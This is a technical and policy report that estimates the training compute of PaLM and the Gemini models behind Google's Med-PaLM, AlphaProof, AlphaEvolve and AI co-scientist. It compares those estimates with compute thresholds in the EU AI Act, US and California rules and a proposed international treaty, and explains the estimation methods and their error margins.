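# Estimated training compute of the base models behind Med-PaLM, AlphaEvolve, AlphaProof and AI co-scientist

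## The four systems, their base models and the cap levels

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Since 2023, legislators and researchers have used it to define thresholds above which a developer must report to a government or take safety measures. Some proposals, none of them yet law, would ban training above a certain amount. A cap low enough to prevent dangerous systems might also have prevented useful ones. Google's Med-PaLM, AlphaProof, AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist are good cases for examining what would have been lost, because their purposes are medical and scientific. Each owes much of its ability to a large general-purpose model, so the effect of a cap on each system depends mostly on how much compute was used to train that model. Google has never disclosed the figure for most of these models.

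### The systems and the models underneath them

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A base model is a general language model that developers build more specialised systems on. Google researchers presented Med-PaLM in December 2022. It answers the kinds of medical questions that appear in licensing exams and that patients ask. Its base model is PaLM, which Google had announced that April. Med-PaLM 2 followed in 2023 with PaLM 2 as its base, so the medical case includes two base models.

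AlphaProof proves mathematical statements in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In July 2024, it and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, the top of the silver-medal range. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had earlier learned chess, shogi and Go by trial and reward. Mathematicians have written too few proofs in Lean to train on, so the developers adapted a second model, from Google's Gemini family, to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean, and the prover trained on the translations. For the contest, people translated the problems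 by hand. AlphaProof's "base model" could therefore mean either the small prover that searched for the proofs or the much larger Gemini model that translated its training problems.

AlphaEvolve writes and improves computer programs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a loop in which language models propose programs, automatic evaluators run and score them, and those that score well go into the prompts for the next round. Gemini Flash, a fast and cheap model, supplies many ideas, and the stronger Gemini Pro supplies fewer and better ones. One result was a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, improving on a 1969 method. The announcement gives no version numbers, but the models were from the Gemini 2.0 generation.

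Gemini 2.0 also underlies AI co-scientist, which proposes research hypotheses and experiments to scientists. In *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, Gottweis and Natarajan (2025) describe six specialised agents, including one that generates hypotheses and another that ranks them, and a supervisor that assigns their tasks. The system suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, and these drugs inhibited leukaemia cells in laboratory tests. Gottweis and Natarajan do not say which variant of Gemini 2.0 the system uses, which matters because variants of one generation can differ a great deal in training compute.

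### Units and terms

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. The two are easy to confuse, and some rules contain both.

The operations in training adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Large language models have billions of parameters. They learn from text split into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Training takes more FLOP when there are more parameters or more tokens, so outsiders can use these two numbers to estimate a total that a company has not published.

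Training usually happens in stages. The first and normally the largest is pretraining, in which the model starts from random parameters and learns general patterns from a broad body of data. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on something narrower, such as medical questions with good answers. Many texts use "post-training" for everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and is scored on how well they worked. The parameters stay fixed after training, and the computation used to answer questions is called run-time compute. AI co-scientist uses a lot of it because its agents debate and revise hypotheses over many rounds. Gottweis and Natarajan report that the results improved, by the system's own ratings, as it used more.

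The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and each step up in the exponent multiplies the amount by ten, so 10^26 is a hundred times 10^24. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using sixteen H100s, AI chips from Nvidia that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, they reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. By the same arithmetic, they would need 73 days for 10^23, twenty years for 10^25 and two centuries for 10^26. Developers reach these totals sooner by using thousands of chips at once.

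### Which operations count

Rules differ on which computation counts toward a model's training total. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's law on large models, which has one of the broader definitions, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The European Union's AI Act likewise refers to the cumulative computation used for training. Under cumulative counting, a specialised system's total is always at least as large as its base model's, so Med-PaLM's total includes all of PaLM's pretraining compute, however little the medical fine-tuning added.

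The broadest rule for counting training compute is in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation. Aguirre also counts data preparation, and when one model produces training material for another, he adds the first model's training compute to the second's total. AlphaProof's total would therefore include the training compute of its Gemini translator. A narrower rule would exclude it, so the verdict on AlphaProof could change with the definition alone.

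Scher and colleagues count training operations either as performed or as their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot reduce the total by training with lower-precision numbers. Nobody applied such a convention to PaLM or Gemini at the time, and it makes little practical difference for estimates that are uncertain by a factor of two or more. The training totals in all these texts exclude run-time compute. A cap on training would therefore have affected AI co-scientist only through Gemini 2.0, however much compute the agents later used.

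### Where the levels come from

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) describes a cap as a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. A duty threshold is much weaker, because a developer who crosses it may continue training but must provide something to a regulator or the public, such as a report or a risk assessment. Of the levels 10^23, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26, only 10^24 comes from a proposal to forbid the training of new models. The rules at 10^25 and 10^26 impose duties but don't prohibit any amount of training. Asking what a cap at 10^25 would have blocked therefore means treating a law's duty threshold as a ban.

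The **10^23** FLOP figure has three separate origins. One is the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on which models count as "general-purpose" under the AI Act. A model counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text, according to the Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its provider must then adopt a copyright policy and give information to companies that build on the model. The guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission says they will guide its enforcement. They are also only indicative. The law firm Freshfields points out that a model for a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, is excluded even if it exceeds 10^23 FLOP, while a broadly capable model below that level may be included. An earlier draft set the threshold at 10^22.

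The number is low by current standards. Another law firm, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, relates it to a model of one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data in *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, reports in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that at least 324 models had probably passed it by May 2025.

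The United States had used the same figure earlier. Executive order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the government on models that had used more than 10^23 operations and had learned primarily from biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes and proteins (Federal Register, 2023). None of the Google base models learned primarily from such data, so this threshold is useful here only as a numerical comparison. The order is no longer in force; AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* entry lists it as defunct.

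The third origin is a limited ban proposed by Scher and colleagues of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They would prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and they define post-training as any further training of a model that existed before their agreement took effect.

**10^24.** Under the main prohibition in the MIRI draft, a coalition of states led by the United States and China would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to declare the run in advance, hand over code and data for inspection, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone could train freely below 10^22. The purpose is to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction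 of humanity. The authors concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they call their numbers guesses for negotiators to revise.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the team's reasons for this guess. The team would rather limit capabilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, whereas they can predict the computation beforehand. Nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, so the team infers that the limit should be well below the computation used for the largest current models. The limit also has to account for improving methods. The post cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one that would have needed nine times as much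 two years earlier.

The resulting limit is strict. MIRI cites a figure of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by the middle of that year. MIRI acknowledges that too low a threshold "would leave a huge amount of value on the table".

Two provisions of the draft make it less strict for systems like Google's. The coalition's technical body could grant exceptions for activities that its director-general considers safe, and the draft gives medical technology as an example. An exception could even permit a supervised training run above 10^24, unless the United States or China vetoed it. These exceptions would help a developer who set out to train a medical model, but they seem less likely to have helped with PaLM, which Google trained for general use before anyone adapted it to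 medicine.

The other provision would let people keep using models from before the agreement, including those far above 10^24, and post-train them up to 10^23. If the agreement had come into force after Google trained PaLM, only the medical fine-tuning would have faced a limit. PaLM itself would have faced the ban at 10^24 only if the agreement had come first, so asking what a cap would have prevented means assuming that it did.

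Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than **10^25 FLOP** is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as having systemic risk. Its provider must notify the EU's AI Office and assess and mitigate the risks, including loss of control over the model. The Commission can also give a model below the threshold this classification, based on criteria that include its number of parameters and the size of its training data. The obligations began on 2 August 2025, after Google had announced all four systems.

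The Act lets the Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that tens of models were about to cross the threshold, that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that the Commission had not committed to one. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25.

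Executive Order 14110 set the threshold at **10^26** for models in general. Companies whose models exceeded it had to tell the government their training plans, who held the model's parameters and how they protected them, and the results of tests in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The threshold was to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better criteria.

California then adopted the same threshold in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, large developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. When Biden signed the federal order, no known model exceeded the threshold. Epoch AI's first estimate above it is for Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, the same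 month Google presented AI co-scientist.

Aguirre's own proposed cap on training, 10^27 FLOP, is above this whole range. He would also prohibit running a model at more than 10^20 FLOP/s, and both limits would remain until an international agreement lifts them. In his sketch for the United States, developers would have to register training runs of 10^25 FLOP or more, and an international agency could later lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms.

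## How training compute is estimated from outside

Developers occasionally publish the training total, as Inflection AI did for Inflection-2 (10^25 FLOP). Otherwise, outsiders can estimate it from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, or from how much arithmetic the chips did during the training run. If they lack the information for either method, they can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. Google published the size and amount of training text for PaLM, and a press leak revealed them for PaLM 2. Estimates for the Gemini models rely on hardware details and test scores.

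### Counting operations

For most language models the count comes down to one formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token of training text. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. The chip multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and works back through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's own parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. It uses the second result to correct the layer before. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* estimates that each of these two calculations takes about as many FLOP as the forward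 pass, so the backward pass takes another 4 FLOP. Changing the parameters adds little, because developers usually do it once for a large batch of tokens.

The European Commission (2025) estimates training compute for several unnamed models in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model took more compute, so parameter count alone is a poor guide. Text counts each time a developer uses it, so in a third example, 61 billion tokens repeated 164 times count as about 10 trillion.

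The formula is approximate. For the original transformer, the 2017 model whose design nearly all language models now follow, it gives about 9.5 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch also counted that model's operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18, so the formula gives about a third more. The excess comes from the model's embeddings, tables in which it looks up a list of numbers for each token, because they contain parameters but need no arithmetic. Embeddings are usually a small share of the parameters in today's much larger models, so the formula is closer for those. The formula also leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text, but the Commission treats this as negligible for large models.

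Mixture-of-experts models need an adjustment because their layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of AI models, counts only the active experts. If a model has 200 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them on any one token, putting the full 200 billion into the formula would overstate its compute tenfold, enough to move it past one of the four cap levels.

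A chip can perform a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, called a multiply-add. Some papers count this as one operation and others as two, so a published total may need doubling before it can be compared with a threshold.

Developers often withhold the parameter count, the token count or both, so analysts have to estimate the missing values. For example, *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, compares its model with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 by assuming the 36 trillion training tokens reported for the earlier Qwen3. It calls its compute figures "an estimate, not a measured total". The figures include some later training stages for its own model but leave out reinforcement learning, and the stages included for other models vary. Two figures from the same formula may therefore cover different parts of training.

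Some researchers have tried to infer a model's undisclosed parameter count from its behaviour. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) attempts this using only queries to the model, but notes that the size may be impossible to infer or the estimate imprecise. It also considers the easier problem of comparing two models' sizes. Such a comparison would help cap a compute estimate only if one model's size were known, and the token count would still be missing.

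### Chips and time

The hardware method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Peak FLOP/s is the highest speed the manufacturer gives for the chip, and utilization is the share of that speed the training run achieved. Epoch's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI presented in 2020. OpenAI said that training its large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. A day has 86,400 seconds. The V100's peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and Epoch assumed a utilization of 30%:

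2,500 × 86,400 × 125 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Two of these inputs are guesses. OpenAI did not say which number format it used, and Epoch assumed 16-bit because a large company training a large model in 2020 would probably have wanted the speed. That choice can matter a good deal. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, reports a week of training on one V100 but does not give the format or specify whether the chip's fast matrix units were used. Epoch estimates that the total is therefore uncertain by a factor of four.

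The other guess is the utilization. Chips run below their peak because they wait for data from memory or other chips, and because developers cannot divide the work perfectly among thousands of them. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large training runs. If utilization is in that range, an analyst who assumes 40% is off by no more than a third. Epoch's examples also include runs outside the range, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 at 25% and Google's LaMDA at 56.5%.

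No single default utilization rate suits every chip. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes only 15 to 35% utilization for pretraining more recent Chinese models on Nvidia's H800. That chip has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower connections between chips. The paper assumes even lower utilization for reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of the time generating attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently.

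Companies also keep training times private. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) often could not establish how long a run had lasted, so in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* they estimated chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours of training. If a company does not name the chip, analysts infer it from the company and the year. For Google, it is usually the generation of the company's own TPU chips in use at the time.

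The two methods agree fairly well when both are possible. Epoch applied both to a handful of models and found that the results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7. It prefers to count operations when it can, because that doesn't require guessing utilization.

Both methods normally measure only the final training run, along with any pretrained model it started from. Developing a model also involves experiments and failed attempts, and Cottier and colleagues put the total compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. The gap can be wider when measured by spending. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute budget in 2024. Most of this extra work is irrelevant to a threshold on a single model, and the Commission tells developers to leave out exploratory experiments. But it does want them to include the compute used to generate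 non-public synthetic training data, even data they later discard. An outsider would rarely know about this.

The Commission lets developers use any method if they believe the result is accurate within 30%. That is a reasonable standard for a company with its own training logs, but someone estimating a closed model's training compute from scattered public facts usually can't come close to that accuracy.

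### Inferring compute from test scores

Benchmark imputation estimates a model's training compute from its score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. This is possible because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. The method needs no information about how the developer trained the model.

To do so, Epoch first collects scores on benchmarks such as MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and GPQA, which has difficult science questions. For each one, it takes the models with known compute and fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly from low scores, climbs through the middle and flattens near the top. A simple version is:

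score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log C − b)))

C is training compute, a sets how steeply the curve climbs, and b is the value of log C at which a model gets half the marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same shape, with a model's general capability in place of log C and the benchmark's difficulty in place of b. For a model with unknown compute, the analyst puts in the score and solves for C:

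log C = b + (1/a) × ln(score / (1 − score))

The last term grows without limit as the score approaches 0 or 100%, so a very easy or very hard test is almost useless for estimating compute. Even in the middle range, small differences in score matter. According to Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. A model that scores six points higher than expected for its compute therefore gets an estimate about three times too high. An error of six points is ordinary, since Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* found an average error of that size when predicting overall benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute.

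To reduce the error, Epoch takes the median of the estimates from all available benchmarks, so one unusual score has little effect on the result. It also fits the curves only to models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama-3 family, meaning those that score at least as well for the compute they used. The models it wanted to estimate, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, were probably more efficient than Llama-3, so including older, less efficient models in the fit would have made the compute estimates too high.

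Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fit a sigmoid to the upper edge of the scores instead of the middle. Their curve shows roughly the best score that developers can expect from a given amount of pretraining compute. Inverting such a curve would give approximately the minimum compute needed to reach a given score, which is useful when a model is suspected of exceeding a compute cap. The curve would go out of date as methods improved.

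### Testing imputation on models with known compute

Epoch AI checked its method with a leave-one-out test. It removed a model with known compute from the data, fitted the curves to the rest, estimated the removed model's compute and compared the estimate with the true figure. It repeated the test with the whole Llama-3 family removed.

| Held-out model | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
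|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama-3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama-3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama-3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
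| Llama-3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

Across all the data, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Imputation overestimated DeepSeek-V2's compute by a factor of 4.6, probably because its developers had trained it unusually efficiently. The errors on Qwen-2.5 72B and the middle Llama-3 model were smaller, but they matter more for a cap at 10^25 FLOP because imputation put both models above the cap when they were actually below it.

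The test needs models with known training compute, and those in the table come from developers who release their models openly. Google's closed models could be more or less efficient than these, and outsiders cannot check which.

Such differences appear to be large. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models on a harder version of MMLU and separated the effect of compute from those of release date and developer. After that adjustment, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th percentile to get the same score. Compute alone explained about a third of the variation in scores. That seems worrying for imputation, although the sample includes many small and specialised models that Epoch would have left out of its fit.

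The relationship between compute and performance is much tighter for the leading models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of these models' performance to compute, and find that efficiency matters more below the frontier. Imputation should therefore work better for a company's largest model than for a small, cheap, heavily optimised one, such as a Gemini Flash model.

### Newer models and reasoning models

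Imputing compute from a model's score tends to overstate it for models newer than those in the fit. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes improving methods as shifting the curve that relates compute to capability to the left, so newer models need less compute to reach the same capability. An analyst who uses the old curve to estimate a new model's compute gets the amount an older model would have needed for the same score.

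Researchers disagree about how fast the curve moves. Mertens and colleagues find that matching a score from late 2024 would have taken 7.5 times more compute in early 2023, a rate of roughly threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a far higher rate by tracking the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute. Unlike the first estimate, it measures how quickly developers can match a level that others have already reached. A curve one year out of date overstates compute about threefold at the slower rate, and at the faster rate its estimates would be too outdated to use within months.

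For this reason, Epoch did not estimate a specific figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro. It judged that the model's training compute probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, because the model performed at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Google had the chips for training on that scale.

Reasoning models cause a separate problem, because part of the improvement in their scores comes from run-time compute, not from training. These models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and their developers use reinforcement learning to make those steps more useful. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1, an early reasoning model, on science and mathematics tests. An analyst who treated o1 as an ordinary model could thus overestimate its training compute by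 about a factor of ten. Epoch does not impute compute for such models, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it again says only that the total was probably above 10^25.

### Confidence grades near a cap

Epoch grades each entry in its database. "Confident" means it expects the true value to be within a factor of 3 of the recorded one, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. These are 90% intervals, so about one true value in ten will fall outside them even if Epoch has judged its own accuracy correctly.

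An entry is graded Confident if the developer reported the details, or if the only missing detail is one with a narrow normal range, such as utilization. An unknown number format, as with MedBERT, can lower the grade to Likely. Entries based mostly on plausible ranges for unreported facts are graded Speculative. Each entry has a single grade for compute, parameters and dataset size, set by the least certain of the three, so the compute figure is sometimes more certain than its grade.

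The cap levels are a factor of ten apart, which makes the grades easy to apply. For example, an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP is twice a cap of 10^25 FLOP. The last column assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, although Epoch does not specify their distribution.

| Grade | 90% range for an estimate of 2 × 10^25 | Cap levels inside the range | Chance that the true value exceeds 10^25 |
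|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 | 10^25 | about 85% |
| Likely | 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 | 10^25, 10^26 | about 70% |
| Speculative | 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 | 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 | about 63% |

A Confident estimate settles the question at this standard only if it is less than a third of the cap or more than three times the cap. A Likely estimate has to differ from the cap by at least a factor of ten. A Speculative estimate can place a model above 10^23 or below 10^26 if it is far enough from that level, but it is little help in judging nearby levels.

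Epoch's published list of models above 10^25 FLOP labels its estimates "High-precision", "Low-precision" or "Speculative", which don't exactly match the database grades. The documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate, but the list labels it Low-precision, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Most imputed figures on the list are also Low-precision, and the leave-one-out errors suggest that a factor of five either way is a reasonable range for them. Speculative entries on the list often have no figure, as with Gemini 2.0 Pro, and the factor of 31 can't be applied in those cases. Epoch names 33 models as probably above the threshold and another 22 that it believes are below but cannot confidently rule out.

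## Med-PaLM and PaLM

PaLM is the only large model behind Google's four systems for which Google published the parameter count, the number of training tokens and the training speed. These figures allow its training compute to be calculated in two ways, and both give about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Google then turned PaLM into Med-PaLM in two steps that added about 0.2% to that compute.

### Two calculations

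Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, describe the largest version of PaLM as a dense model with 540 billion parameters. "Dense" means that it has no separate experts, so all of its parameters count. Google trained it on 780 billion tokens and used each of them once, according to Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, the paper that introduced Med-PaLM. The standard formula gives:

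6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), a paper led by Google researchers, lists the same total and puts it at roughly eight times GPT-3's. The figures match to three digits, which suggests that the listed one comes from the same formula rather than a separate measurement.

The second calculation starts from the speed of the run. Google's technical paper on PaLM reported 238,300 tokens per second at 46.2% utilization. Both figures are second-hand, from *PaLM*, a summary of the paper on a personal blog, but Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* also gives the utilization as 46%. At that speed, the training text would take:

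780 billion ÷ 238,300 ≈ 3.27 million seconds, or about 38 days

PaLM trained on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips, each with a peak of 275 trillion FLOP/s, so the hardware method gives:

6,144 × 275 trillion × 0.462 × 3.27 million ≈ 2.55 × 10^24 FLOP

The two results differ by only 1%, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Google calculated the utilization from the speed:

utilization = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ combined peak FLOP/s of the chips

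Multiplying by this utilization cancels out the number of chips and their peak speed, leaving the number of tokens times the FLOP per token, which is the first calculation again. The second calculation confirms that Google's published figures are consistent with one another, but it can't reveal an error in the parameter count or the token count.

It also explains the 1% difference. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), which follows PaLM's method, gives the FLOP per token as:

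6N + 12LHQT

N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, H the number of attention heads in each layer, Q the size of a head and T the length of the text. The second term covers attention, the comparison of tokens with one another, which the standard formula leaves out. PaLM's speed and utilization imply 3.28 trillion FLOP per token, while the standard formula gives 6 × 540 billion, or 3.24 trillion, so attention made up about 1% of the compute. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a share of about 2% for a much newer model.

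### Why Google gives two utilization figures

Narang and Chowdhery's announcement gives PaLM's utilization during training as 57.8% rather than 46.2% because the higher figure counts operations again when the chips repeated them.

The repetition saves memory. During the forward pass, each layer produces intermediate results called activations, which the backward pass uses to calculate how the parameters should change. Storing all the activations of a 540-billion-parameter model would take a lot of memory, so the training program discards many of them and computes them again when the backward pass reaches their layer. *Hardware* FLOPs utilization counts these repeated operations, while *model* FLOPs utilization leaves them out. Google prefers model FLOPs utilization because it corresponds directly to training speed, whereas recomputing more would raise hardware utilization without making training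 finish any sooner.

Dividing 57.8 by 46.2 gives 1.25, so the chips performed about a quarter more operations than the model required. The extra operations were repeated work. Recomputing the whole forward pass would have added a third, because it takes 2 of the 6 FLOP per parameter, so PaLM's training program must have recomputed about three-quarters of that pass.

Putting 57.8% into the hardware formula gives 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a reasonable estimate of the operations the chips performed in 38 days of uninterrupted training, but it isn't comparable with totals from the standard formula, which exclude recomputation. The difference is nearly as large as the 30% error the European Commission allows in developers' own estimates.

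Both figures were high for the time. Google calculated model utilization at 21% for GPT-3, 30% for Megatron-Turing NLG, which is similar in size to PaLM, and 32% for DeepMind's Gopher. Google cautions that PaLM's figure is not directly comparable, because PaLM runs two parts of each layer in parallel while the other models run them in sequence. If Google had not published PaLM's utilization, an analyst who assumed 30%, based on these earlier models, would have underestimated PaLM's compute by about a third, even with the correct training time.

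### How long the chips were in use

The 38 days are a calculated minimum, and the real run took 64 days. AI compute researcher Lennart Heim quotes the PaLM paper as saying that Google used 6,144 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for another 336 hours, "including some downtime and repeated steps". That is about 8.4 million chip-hours, while training on 780 billion tokens at full speed would have needed only 5.6 million.

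Other Google sources support the larger number. A slide presentation on the TPU v4 (Jouppi and Swing, 2023) gives 56 days on 6,144 chips, or 8.3 million chip-hours. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022) equates about half of PaLM's training budget with 4.4 million chip-hours, which implies a total of a little under 9 million.

These figures are harder to reconcile with *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023), which reports that PaLM's training sustained 57.8% of peak performance over 50 days. At that rate, the chips would have processed about 1.03 trillion tokens, a third more than PaLM's training text. The 57.8% probably describes the speed of normal training, excluding the interruptions. The Beam report makes this distinction for its own model, whose utilization was 21% in steady operation but 18% averaged over all training steps, because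 training ran slowly after each restart.

The distinction matters for the hardware method because an outsider is more likely to learn how long a company used its chips than how much of that time was productive. Applying 46.2% utilization to all 8.4 million chip-hours gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1.5 times the result of the standard formula. A utilization of 30%, the bottom of Epoch AI's typical range, would give the right answer, and the full range gives estimates from 2.5 to 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

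Some of the extra time also went into real computation. When a run goes wrong, engineers return to an earlier saved copy of the model and train again from there, so the chips repeat steps that add nothing to the final token count. Google has not said how much of the lost time was spent idle and how much on repeated steps. The chips performed about 3.2 × 10^24 operations in total, including recomputation, if they were idle for all of the lost time, and 4.8 × 10^24 if they ran at 57.8% utilization throughout. Even the higher figure is less than twice the standard estimate and leaves PaLM between the same two cap levels, 10^24 and 10^25.

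### From PaLM to Flan-PaLM

After pretraining alone, PaLM did not follow instructions reliably and sometimes repeated a question instead of answering it. Google therefore fine-tuned it on more than 1,800 language tasks phrased as instructions, some with worked examples and some with step-by-step reasoning. This is called instruction tuning, and Google named the resulting model Flan-PaLM.

*Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, 2022) reports that instruction tuning took only 0.2% as much compute as pretraining. For PaLM, that is about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Instruction tuning changed all 540 billion parameters, so each token took as much compute as in pretraining, but it used far fewer tokens. The standard formula gives about 1.6 billion, compared with 780 billion in pretraining.

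A similar experiment suggests this amount is ordinary for adapting a model of PaLM's size. Tay and colleagues gave PaLM a short second stage of pretraining in which it also learned to fill gaps in text. That stage used 1.3 billion tokens and added 0.16% to the compute.

### The medical step

Flan-PaLM did well on multiple-choice medical exams, but its longer answers to patients' questions were often incomplete or potentially harmful. Singhal and colleagues tried to correct this with prompt tuning rather than by retraining the whole model, partly because of the computing cost and partly because good answers from clinicians are expensive to collect.

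Med-PaLM is Flan-PaLM with 1.84 million additional numbers in front of its input. PaLM represents each input token as a list of 18,432 numbers, and Singhal and colleagues placed 100 extra lists of this length, called a soft prompt, in front of every input. These lists do not correspond to actual words. They started as random numbers, and training adjusted them until Flan-PaLM's answers became more like a set of examples written by clinicians. The researchers left all 540 billion of the model's own parameters unchanged.

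Singhal and colleagues used only 40 examples in the original paper, but Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) give the number as 65 in the version published in *Nature*. Training lasted 200 steps with 32 examples in each, so the model processed 6,400 examples in total, with each one repeated many times.

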